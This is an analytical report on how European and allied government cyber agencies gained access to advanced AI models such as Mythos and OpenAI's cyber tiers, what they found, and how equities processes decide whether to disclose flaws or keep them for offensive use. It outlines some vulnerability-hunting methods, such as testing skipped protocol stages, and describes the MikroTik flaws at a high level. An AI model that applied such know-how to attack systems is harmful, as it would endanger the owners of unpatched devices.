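A US export restriction in June then complicated the talks. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide. The government lifted the restriction on June 30, but at first only approved American organizations got Mythos 5 back.

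On September 10, more than three months after the offer, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, by then the latest version. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that AISI, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, had not received 5.1 either. Anthropic declined to comment.

ENISA received GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI launched it. OpenAI was clearly faster, but the two cases differ in important ways. By September OpenAI had been supplying European agencies for some time, and it gave even many approved users Astra with the standard cyber safeguards. OpenAI has not said which safeguards applied to ENISA.

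### Access to study a model and access to use one

A regulator or testing institute wants to know what a model could do in the wrong hands. AISI, for example, can find this out with a limited number of tests and then publish its results. A national cyber agency wants to use the model on real software repeatedly, for as long as new flaws keep appearing, and needs to pass its findings on to the software's makers.

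European officials and journalists often discussed access for supervisors and access for network defenders together in 2026. OpenAI offered its models to the AI Office, which supervises AI developers, under the same plan that covered agencies defending networks. Regnier welcomed the offer for supervisory reasons, saying it would help officials monitor the model's deployment and address security concerns, while Osborne talked about defending utilities. OpenAI's later list includes only defenders, not the AI Office, so it is unclear whether the office ever used the models.

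The AI Act gives the Commission a legal route to the first kind of access. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can request access to advanced models for evaluation, demand measures to reduce risk, and fine developers that do not comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Regnier said in May that the Commission would use these powers to get Mythos "if needed". The Next Web's claim that the Act cannot compel an American company to share its model with European regulators is therefore too strong.

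The power may still not have applied to Mythos when Europe first wanted access to the model. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that the Act covers models on the EU market and cases where people in the EU use a system's output. It was unclear whether the Act covered a model that Anthropic did not offer in Europe but someone elsewhere used to attack European systems. Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on sale.

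ENISA's access in September was probably not, as Punto Informatico presents it, one of the first practical uses of the AI Act's power to examine models. The Commission holds that power, not ENISA, and Regnier attributed the result to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. A successful demand under the Act would let the Commission evaluate a model, but it would not entitle ENISA or a national agency to use the model on Europe's own software.

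The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates testing models for risk from testing them for defensive use. An evaluation body, due in 2027, would test models for the risks they pose and help developers comply with the Act. A secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, would let public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure test how well AI does defensive work before they use it on sensitive systems.

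The British case shows how the two kinds of access could merge. If Axios, the only source for this claim, is right, the intelligence services got Mythos Preview through AISI, whose public role is to test models. The Decoder's summary does not explain what the services did with the model, and they might only have helped to test it. But a developer that approved an institute for safety testing would have learned little about an intelligence service using the model through it.

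### What is public about the terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Commission have not published any full agreement between a developer and a foreign government for these programs. Their statements and the press coverage give only parts of the terms.

| Term | ENISA's access to Mythos | Government access to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible staff | Not stated | Not stated |
| Permitted tasks | Defensive use only | "Authorized security work": reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming flaws, developing and testing fixes |
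| Logging | Not stated | Not stated for governments; OpenAI's general policy calls for monitoring |
| Hosting | Not stated; Glasswing partners could use Anthropic's own service or Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds | Not stated |
| Price | Undecided in June; Glasswing partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens | Not stated |

Techzine reports that ENISA is limited to defensive use, which is the clearest restriction on the agency. The rule's effect depends largely on how Anthropic interprets it. Defenders also need working exploits, so the rule may still let ENISA produce the same code that an attacker would want. ENISA has no offensive unit, so the rule is easier for it to follow than it would be for some national bodies.

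OpenAI does not say which tier any of its government users has. The omission matters because "access to our cyber models" could mean Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, which interrupts routine defensive work less often, or Daybreak Red, the higher tier, which will build a complete attack.

OpenAI's general terms give some idea of what it would require of a government. Besides the attestations and monitoring that companies already accept, its April plan calls for basic security commitments and reporting of abuse. If the risk rises, OpenAI can cut a user's quota, move the user to a lower tier, or end access. OpenAI has not said whether a government can negotiate exceptions, such as one that would keep OpenAI from seeing which government networks are vulnerable.

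Neither company's main program documents contain separate criteria for foreign governments. OpenAI has its own application form for governments and promised "pathways" for them in its April plan, but the examples it gave were American federal, state and local bodies. Anthropic named no government recipients in its June announcement and gave no rules for choosing them. The nearest thing to a published government standard is in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, where Anthropic asks a government red team for the same evidence as a company's, apart from proof of a security program. Anthropic does not explain there how it would choose between two states whose testers are equally skilled.

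The Commission complained in its July action plan that developers who restrict access often do not make clear which criteria they apply or how they decide, and that this could keep European authorities from getting the models in time. In response, it plans to develop a guidance document with ENISA by the end of 2026, called the European Blueprint for structured access. The Blueprint is meant to set criteria for different kinds of recipient, including EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers. It would also cover security requirements, a common procedure for granting access, and what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access.

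The Blueprint will impose no new obligations on developers, so OpenAI or Anthropic could ignore it. It might still help them, because instead of assessing 27 national governments separately, they could check whether an agency meets a standard that all 27 have accepted. The Commission also wants to explore buying access jointly.

Participants in the planned testing platform would bring their own model accounts and tools, pay their own costs, and take responsibility for their own methods, under shared rules on security and confidentiality. ENISA would choose the participants and combine their results. An agency without its own agreement with a developer could therefore join the platform and still have no advanced model to test there.

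### Who is on the list

The confirmed recipients are close partners of the United States, and all except NATO's agency are purely European. Britain, France, Germany and Poland belong to NATO. ENISA serves the whole EU, including members outside NATO such as Austria and Ireland. Ukraine belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, so access did not require membership in either. The group fits OpenAI's description of democratic allies and partners, but OpenAI has not explained why it approved these bodies or whether it turned others away.

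Glasswing's June expansion reached further. The Financial Times, citing an unnamed source, listed 14 countries with new member organizations, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list. Eight are NATO members: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The others are Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland. Neither Singapore nor any Gulf state is on the list, but the list is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries.

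A country can be on that list without its government having access. The South Korean members named by the Financial Times, Samsung, SK Telecom and SK Hynix, are all companies. An Indian or Japanese entry could also be a bank, a power company or a software maker. NATO and ENISA were the only public bodies among the new partners named in the coverage. Anthropic said it chose organizations by how much harm an attack on their code would cause, and did not mention alliances.

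Most of the confirmed government recipients do civil work. Ukraine's ministry is using Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure, even though the country is at war. NCIA is the main exception, because it protects the networks of a military alliance. Britain's intelligence services, which reportedly have access, would be a second. Public lists probably understate military and intelligence access, since intelligence services have good reason to keep their suppliers secret and developers can leave them out of announcements.

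## What have government defenders achieved with this access?

Two of the public bodies with access have found software flaws. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. ENISA found four in software that EU institutions use. The makers have published fixes for all ten. In November 2026, ENISA also reported on a review of 27 software projects that it carried out with CERT-EU, the incident-response team for EU institutions. OpenAI reports no flaws found or fixed by its other government users: NATO's communications agency, the French and German cyber agencies, and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

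### CERT Polska and the MikroTik routers

The fullest account of any government's use is CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026). The most serious problem in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's routers, was a pair of flaws that CERT Polska named MikroTrick. Together, they let an attacker take full control of a router without a password if the router accepted connections from the internet over SSH, a protocol for administering machines remotely. One of the flaws was in how RouterOS handled usernames. An attacker who logged in with a name that began with a forbidden character could gain full administrator rights.

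CERT Polska (2026) credits the researcher Sławomir Rozbicki with discovering the flaws. The team used GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers companies only in its higher tier, and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. It got both through Government and Trust Agency Collaboration, an OpenAI program for public bodies.

The researchers chose which parts of RouterOS to search and supervised the work. They built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines and gave the models documentation of the system and rules for testing safely. An AI agent then set up and restored the machines, compared versions of RouterOS, read compiled code and technical standards, and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. One especially effective technique was to treat a network protocol as a series of stages and test what happened when somebody skipped, repeated or reordered them. At least one of the six flaws is of this kind.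 A service for measuring connection speed let users reach a stage meant for logged-in users without logging in, and two other mistakes in the code then allowed an attacker to read parts of the router's memory or crash it.

The team confirmed every suspected flaw on a real RouterOS system, ran control tests, and repeated the result on a clean machine before judging its impact. CERT Polska says the models sped up the analysis considerably. But they did not replace the most laborious work, which was preparing useful background on RouterOS, designing the laboratory, choosing directions, weeding out false conclusions and documenting what each flaw could do.

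MikroTik released fixed versions and, for the first time, sent a phone notification to customers who had its app. The Dutch government's cybersecurity center, NCSC-NL (2026), issued an advisory listing the updates. eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* (2026) dates the first known successful attacks using the pair of flaws to September 2, one day before the fixes came out. CERT Polska confirmed that the update stops the attacks it had seen, but installing it may not remove an intruder who got in earlier.

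The attacks make this better evidence of benefit than most discoveries, because attackers never use the great majority of flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and could confirm attacks on only 14 (1.3%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The rate for all flaws was about the same. CERT Polska's advisory does not estimate how many routers the attackers took over or how many owners installed the update, so it does not show how many attacks the work prevented.

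### ENISA's four flaws and the review of 27 projects

Much less is public about how ENISA worked. OpenAI links to a published fix for each of the four flaws, which is good evidence that they were real. OpenAI does not say who directed the search, how serious the flaws were or how ENISA tested their impact.

ENISA and CERT-EU used several frontier models for the joint review, including OpenAI models that they accessed through Daybreak. They also used a security plug-in for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI does not name the other models, but Mythos 5 may have been among them because ENISA had been testing it since September. The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as genuine, which works out to 84.

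The 95% figure measures precision, the share of reported problems that turn out to be real (84 of 88). High precision matters to maintainers, who lose hours to every false report. But a tool that reports one obvious flaw and misses fifty others has perfect precision and is still of little use. To learn how much the models missed, the agencies would have needed to test them on software with known flaws. The rate also doesn't measure severity, so a trivial bug counts as much as one that gives an attacker full control of the machine.

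The figure covers only the issues that maintainers had assessed. OpenAI does not say how many are still waiting, and if maintainers dealt with the clearest reports first, the rate for the rest will probably be lower. It also does not explain how the agencies chose the 27 projects or how their staff checked findings before reporting them, and both could change the result a great deal. Neglected code is likely to contain more easy flaws than code that experts have examined for years, and experienced staff who discard weak findings will raise the precision of any model. OpenAI credits the result to "combining AI with human expertise".

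Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool cURL, had a much worse experience. He said in November that Anthropic had sent him 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). cURL had been receiving good AI-assisted reports since at least April, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), so there may have been few serious flaws left to find. His results therefore don't show that the European agencies had better models.

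### Ten flaws beside Glasswing's ten thousand

Anthropic announced in June that the roughly 50 original Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. That figure isn't directly comparable with the much smaller European ones because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (CERT Polska) | Flaws in one product | Fixed |
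| 4 (ENISA) | Flaws in software that EU institutions use | Fixed |
| 84 of 88 (ENISA and CERT-EU) | Issues of unstated severity in 27 projects | Confirmed by maintainers |
| More than 10,000 (Glasswing partners, June 2026) | Flaws rated high or critical | Found |
| 37,966 (Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, November 2026) | Findings, most of them not yet in Anthropic's public register | 217 fixed |

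The Glasswing partners also had far more resources than CERT Polska. They include some of the world's largest software companies and had up to $100 million in credits to use. They were mostly scanning their own code, and a company can confirm a flaw in its own product and schedule the fix itself. CERT Polska was examining another company's product without the maker's inside knowledge, and then had to bring the maker in. The ratio of the two numbers therefore can't show which model or access program works better.

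Few of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard had been fixed, according to a report by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck that Infosecurity Magazine covered in November. Only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings had reached Anthropic's public register. Of those, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, which left 5,276 real and distinct flaws. Maintainers had received reports on 4,866 that remained unfixed, and another 193 were waiting for Anthropic to report them. The remaining 217 had been fixed, about 0.6% of all findings. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the register but marked only 15 flaws as fixed.

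Garrity concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers with "underwhelming findings". The program has probably achieved more than the public count of fixes shows, because a bank has no reason to list repairs to its internal systems in a public register. But his criticism holds for open-source software, where a volunteer has to deal with each report and the public can see whether a fix follows.

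### Checking, reporting and patching

Anthropic acknowledged in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Once a model flags a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and check whether it is already known. They must then tell the maintainer privately and agree on when to publish. The maintainer writes a fix and tests that it doesn't break anything else, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

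Anthropic itself has a backlog at the first step, checking candidate flaws. On October 8 it said it had found more than 29,000 and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. If it had done all of that since April, its pace was about 1,000 a month, and the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two more years even if its models found nothing else. Anthropic responded by releasing a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and sort the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Both measures get findings out faster but leave maintainers to check them.

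Maintainers have little time to spare. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of newly published flaws each month doubled in 2026. Christopher Robinson, technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers used to struggle with poor AI-written reports and now face a flood of genuine ones. The foundation for PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of the web, has two full-time employees and 13 contractors, according to UA.News' *Palo Alto Networks reports tenfold rise in incidents*, which relays a Politico Europe article. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, added that AI still produces false or exaggerated reports.

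Installing patches, the last step, is also slow. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports on an ENISA survey of companies that manage IT systems for others, which found that 45% took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. Attackers can sometimes turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within hours, and many attacks begin before a patch exists. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026) cites a Google estimate that the first attack comes, on average, seven days before the patch.

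A patch can increase the risk to anyone who installs it late, because people can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what it fixed. CERT Polska published its MikroTik findings sooner than planned, without the exploit code, because outsiders had reconstructed some of the flaws from the fixed software.

AI can do some of the work after a vulnerability is found, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches. But somebody has to check those patches, and Help Net Security warns that this may become another bottleneck and that automatic updates can take systems down. The European Commission planned a pilot for late 2026 to patch the most critical open-source software faster, according to its *AI and Cyber Action plan factsheet* (2026).

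### An agency with few staff

A small national cyber agency could easily end up with more suspected flaws than it can check. Even for a single family of routers, CERT Polska needed people who could read compiled code, build a safe laboratory and recognize a false result. An agency with only a few analysts would have to take one off other work, such as responding to ongoing attacks. If it sent unchecked results to software makers, it would add to the backlog that Stenberg and others are working through, and makers might soon stop taking its reports seriously.

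A smaller agency could still benefit from access by searching only a few products its country depends on, especially ones larger agencies are unlikely to examine. CERT Polska probably did more good by finding six flaws in one widely used product than it would have by producing several hundred unverified findings. The agency could also leave discovery to others and use a model to sort incoming reports, identify which national systems run the affected software, and test patches before hospitals or power companies install them. Much of that work needs no exploit, so the lower access tier might be enough.

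Small agencies will receive a large number of vulnerability reports whether or not they have access. When Glasswing partners or foreign researchers publish a flaw, the agency has to warn the organizations in its country that use the software. In a country whose IT providers take three months to install a critical patch, faster patching would probably prevent more attacks than finding another ten flaws.

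### Would they have found the flaws anyway?

The published results don't show how much trusted access helped the defenders, because nobody ran the same search without it. A fair test would give two equally skilled teams the same software and the same time, one with a cyber-permissive model and the other with the standard version, and compare the flaws each team confirmed. The ENISA and CERT-EU figure can't be used for this comparison because it combines the results of all the models they tried.

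Publicly available models can find many security issues. The Amsterdam security company Hadrian ran an AI-assisted search of open-source applications, a dozen of which the Dutch government uses, and claimed to have found hundreds of issues within hours. Hadrian later released a tool that works with models anyone can buy, according to Techzine. Hadrian sells security testing, so it benefits from the claim, and Techzine doesn't say how many of the issues were serious.

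CERT Polska doesn't separate what GPT-5.5-Cyber contributed from what GPT-5.6 Sol did. Access may have mattered most when the team confirmed the flaws, because standard models tend to refuse to write scripts that break into a router without a password. Standard models often agree to read code for mistakes, and Sol did better on OpenAI's own test of finding flaws than the specialized model released after it. The researchers could have written the break-in scripts themselves, so the permissive model may have saved them time without changing what they found.

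The recipients were also skilled before they had access. CERT Polska's researchers already knew how to take apart a router's software, and CERT-EU was adapting its services to AI-driven discovery by spring 2026. Their results show what experts can do with these models, and an agency without such people might do much worse. It might also gain more in relative terms if the model supplies expertise its staff lack, but no published case tests either possibility.

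Most of what is public about ENISA's work comes from OpenAI, which sells the models and has an incentive to pick its best examples. If another agency searched for three months and found nothing, neither the agency nor the developer would be likely to announce it. CERT Polska's advisory deserves more weight because the team wrote it for router owners and described the models' limits, and MikroTik's fixes corroborate the findings.

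NATO's token count measures only use, since an agent consumes tokens whether or not it finds a flaw. OpenAI also mentions a training stream at the Crossed Swords exercise, where participants built AI agents for cyber operations and tested them with Daybreak. This gave NATO's specialists practice with the tools, but OpenAI doesn't say whether their defensive work improved afterwards.

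## Where do states place their defensive and offensive cyber units?

CERT Polska and ENISA reported the flaws they found to the software's makers, and neither has an offensive unit that might have wanted to keep the flaws secret. Many national defenders work much closer to their state's offensive units. In Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, they belong to a signals-intelligence agency, which intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks to collect information. France, Germany and Poland have civilian defenders. China requires companies to report flaws to a ministry, and researchers have traced those reports to its intelligence services.

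| State | Main defender | Where it sits | Who breaks into foreign networks | How a flaw could reach them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | NCSC | Inside GCHQ | GCHQ and the National Cyber Force | A decision under GCHQ's equities process |
| Canada | Cyber Centre | Inside CSE | CSE | A decision under CSE's equities framework |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Inside ASD | ASD | A decision under ASD's release principles |
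| New Zealand | NCSC | Inside GCSB | GCSB | A decision inside GCSB |
| United States | NSA for military and classified networks, CISA for civil ones | Defense Department; Homeland Security | NSA and Cyber Command | A decision by several departments |
| France | ANSSI | Under the prime minister | Foreign intelligence service, armed forces | Coordination between agencies |
| Germany | BSI | Interior Ministry | Foreign intelligence service, armed forces | Cooperation between agencies |
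| Poland | CERT Polska | State research institute | Armed forces, intelligence services | Cooperation among three national teams |
| China | Industry ministry and CNCERT | Central government | Ministry of State Security, armed forces | Compulsory reports, then sharing |

### Defenders inside a signals-intelligence agency

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies and the public and helps them through serious attacks. It is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, which runs the offensive National Cyber Force jointly with the Ministry of Defence. When GCHQ (2018) first published its procedure for handling security flaws, it acknowledged keeping some of them secret because it judges that secrecy serves national security better than disclosure.

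Suppose an NCSC analyst uses an AI model to find a zero-day in a widely used router. Specialists from across the intelligence agencies would assess it, and a board would decide whether to tell the maker. If the board kept the flaw secret, GCHQ's operators could use it to enter a foreign network. The NCSC would have a say, but the analyst couldn't decide alone to report the flaw to the maker.

In Canada, a single statute, the CSE Act of 2019, gives the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) the tasks of collecting foreign intelligence, protecting networks and carrying out cyber operations abroad. CSE's defensive arm is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre). The agency's published framework for handling flaws covers those it finds through operational research or obtains in other ways. The panel that must bring flaws forward includes both Cyber Centre experts and signals-intelligence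 staff. A flaw that the Cyber Centre found through trusted access would therefore seem to fall under the framework, and CSE could keep it for intelligence or foreign operations.

Australia's Intelligence Services Act 2001 likewise gives the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) both defensive and offensive work. Under the release principles it published in 2019, ASD tells makers about flaws in their products by default, with exceptions for flaws that offer an important opportunity to collect foreign intelligence. In 2023, New Zealand moved CERT NZ, a civil incident-response team in the business ministry, into its NCSC, which is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCSB. Combining them lets a small country avoid paying for two teams with similar skills.

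In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects military and classified systems, while CISA, a civil agency, helps everyone else protect theirs. The NSA's director also leads Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations. This arrangement dates to October 2008, when a five-person team found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware on a classified military network. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, recalled that the defense secretary told him the following Monday to set up a command combining the NSA's intelligence powers with military ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026). The intelligence powers come from Title 50 of US law and the military powers from Title 10.

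The NSA was reorganizing in autumn 2026. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the agency was creating five organizations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Cybersecurity would have its own "mission director", who would still report to the same agency head as the people who support combat and gather intelligence.

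### How an equities process works

An equity here is an interest that part of a government has in a flaw. Defenders want the maker to fix the flaw, while intelligence officers may want it to stay open. An equities process brings them together to decide whether to have it fixed. Britain, the United States and Canada publish their versions, which have similar structures but different rules.

| | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
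|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A GCHQ board, with other departments "as required"; the chair usually comes from the NCSC | A board of ten departments and agencies, including the Defense Department and the CIA | A board that the Cyber Centre and signals intelligence chair jointly; police and domestic intelligence also have seats |
| Starting position | Tell the maker | Tell the maker | None stated; whichever choice best protects Canada |
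| If members disagree | NCSC's chief executive, then GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary | A vote, then an appeal to the National Security Council | Heads of the Cyber Centre and signals intelligence, then CSE's chief |
| Review of flaws it keeps | Within 12 months | Every year | At least every 12 months |
| Outside check | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Reports to Congress | A review agency and a committee of parliamentarians |

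The British test for keeping a flaw secret is whether doing so has a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to *The Equities Process*, published by the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPCO), who oversees how the intelligence agencies use their powers. GCHQ exempts some flaws from the process, including those in products that the maker no longer supports and those that a partner has shared after a similar review.

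The US *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) gives priority to disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. Officials consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against how much the flaw would help an operation and whether another method would work as well. They also consider the effect on American companies and foreign relations if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public. A White House official directs the process, and the NSA is its secretariat. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners can restrict what the government discloses.

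CSE asks similar questions, plus some practical ones about the maker. If its staff judge that a company cannot or will not fix a flaw responsibly, CSE may delay telling the company. CSE also considers whether it already has a comparable way to achieve the same result. AI might often change that answer, because an agency that can find ten ways into a router has less reason to keep any one of them secret.

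Outsiders can check who is supposed to decide whether to disclose a flaw and by what test, but seldom what the board decided. According to an unclassified American summary for 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. The summary omits the number kept, so outsiders can't calculate the share disclosed. British oversight goes deeper but is mostly secret. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* records that the overseers observed a board meeting that year and planned to attend at least one more. They began this work at the request of GCHQ's director, and it has had a statutory basis since December 2022.

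*The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a statement by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication but objected that almost all the decision-makers come from the intelligence community. The group wanted seats for industry and organizations outside government. A seat for the NCSC may not answer the objection. SecurityWeek quotes a British committee report that found "unresolved tensions" in the NCSC's position as part of GCHQ, and the NCSC's chief executive at the time was also a GCHQ director.

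AI could also overwhelm these boards. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the coming surge of AI-found flaws requires changes to the American process, which Michael Daniel ran as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. A board of ten departments can discuss a few dozen flaws a year. If an agency found thousands, it would need either automatic disclosure for most of them or a much faster way to weigh competing interests. A backlog would have the same effect as keeping the flaws secret, since nobody tells the maker while a case is waiting.

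The American government has created another route for reporting flaws that companies find with AI. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and passes flaws to makers through an established disclosure platform. The Treasury and CISA run it with the Department of War (as the Defense Department now calls itself), which also contains the NSA and Cyber Command. The clearinghouse is meant to get flaws fixed, but it is unclear whether the department's intelligence staff see reports before the makers do, or whether the equities process applies to these flaws. The 2017 policy governing that process covers newly discovered flaws that the government learns of, which on a plain reading might include them.

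### Civil defenders in France, Germany and Poland

France separates its cyber defense agency, ANSSI, from the foreign intelligence service and the armed forces' cyber command, which break into other countries' systems. ANSSI belongs to the office that coordinates defense and security policy for the prime minister. A 2018 government review endorsed this separation and formalized a coordination center where ANSSI, the intelligence services and the military discuss major attacks.

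A flaw could therefore reach operators through conversations between agencies, but an operator could not take it from a shared database or order an ANSSI analyst to hand it over. The prime minister has authority over both sides and could arrange more sharing. France has published no equities process like Britain's, so the rule for such a case is not public. ANSSI is also receiving more material, because a 2023 law requires software publishers to notify it of significant flaws in their products.

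Germany's BSI is a civil agency under the Interior Ministry, while the foreign intelligence service answers to the Chancellery. But the Interior Ministry also supervises the federal police, the domestic intelligence service and ZITiS, an agency that develops surveillance tools for them. With a court's permission, German police may install software on a suspect's device to read messages, which sometimes requires an unpatched flaw. BSI therefore has the same minister as the agencies that want such flaws.

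The Federal Constitutional Court considered this conflict in a 2021 case about police powers in Baden-Württemberg. It dismissed the complaint as inadmissible but held that the state has a duty to help protect people's devices from outsiders. Authorities need not report every flaw immediately, but they need rules for weighing the risk to everyone who uses a product against the flaw's value to an investigation. The reasoning matters for a developer because a ministry responsible for both defense and spying still has a conflict of interest, even if it separates the defenders from the spies.

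CERT Polska, based at the state research institute NASK, is one of Poland's three national incident-response teams under a 2018 law. The Internal Security Agency, a domestic intelligence service, runs another for government bodies. The Defense Ministry runs the third through its cyber forces, which also train for offensive operations. The law requires the three teams to cooperate and exchange information.

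CERT Polska told MikroTik about the flaws in its routers, but the law also gives it legitimate reasons to tell the other two teams, since soldiers and ministries use those routers. A colleague who received a warning before the patch could then exploit the flaw, even though the warning itself would have been proper. It is unclear whether the other two teams also have access to OpenAI's models.

### China's compulsory reports

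The Western processes apply mainly to flaws that the government finds or buys. The Chinese state also learns of flaws that companies find. Under the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, a company must report a flaw in its own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, usually long before a patch exists. Researchers may not publish a flaw before it is fixed without consulting the authorities, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

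In late 2021, the ministry suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the Log4j flaw. The company had found the flaw, a serious fault in software that runs on a huge number of servers, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the code.

In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the reports go. The ministry shares its data with CNCERT, the national incident-response center. CNCERT shares flaws with partners that include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts much of China's hacking abroad. Its partners have also included a university and a security company with past links to military hacking. Earlier research by Recorded Future, a security company, found that a national flaw database run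 by the Ministry of State Security published some serious flaws unusually late, which suggested that officials were first checking whether the flaws were useful for hacking.

This establishes a channel, but no one has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's report to a Chinese attack. Microsoft came closest in 2022, when it said that more frequent use of zero-days by Chinese hackers probably reflected the first full year of the rules. It inferred this from timing, however, and Chinese groups were also getting better at finding flaws themselves. A company's report normally leads to a patch eventually, so the rules may give the security ministry a head start of days or weeks on flaws it did not have to find.

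The EU's reporting duty is narrower than China's. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report to national incident-response teams and ENISA any flaw that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Security experts had warned in an open letter that governments could misuse such a collection of flaws. The EU duty carries less risk than the Chinese one because attackers are already using each flaw, though another government could still exploit it before it is patched.

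### The NSA and Mythos

The strongest evidence that a state uses one AI model for both cyber defense and offense comes from the United States. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, citing "people familiar with the arrangement". About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping staff use the model and customize it for specialized tasks. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the sources expected Mythos to be useful for entering networks in countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations.

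The headlines of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* and WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) went further than this, suggesting that attacks were already under way. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, describes the agency as exploring offensive use and says it is unclear whether anyone has used the model in a live operation. These articles all rely on the same Financial Times report, so they do not corroborate it.

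Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has confirmed the arrangement, and neither appears to have denied it. *Η NSA φέρεται να προετοιμάζει το Mythos της Anthropic για χρήση* (2026), from the Greek site in.gr, noted that neither had answered requests for comment. The NSA's basic access to Mythos is better supported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had already reported it in April from two sources, one of whom said the Defense Department was using the model more widely. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with it.

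According to Curry, the NSA first used Mythos defensively, on its own systems, and then began testing Microsoft's for flaws. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) describes reports that the tests found several flaws in the NSA's own cybersecurity systems. The work on Microsoft products could serve defense or offense, because American agencies use Windows and want it patched, but many of the foreign governments that the NSA spies on use it too. The equities board would choose between these purposes only after the model had found the flaws.

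If the account is right, the NSA did not trick Anthropic. The company's own engineers were there, and its dispute with the Pentagon was about mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, not espionage abroad. So the case shows that one agency can use the same model for both defense and offense, but not that an agency would hide the offensive use from a developer. It is harder to say whether a developer could detect a hidden transfer.

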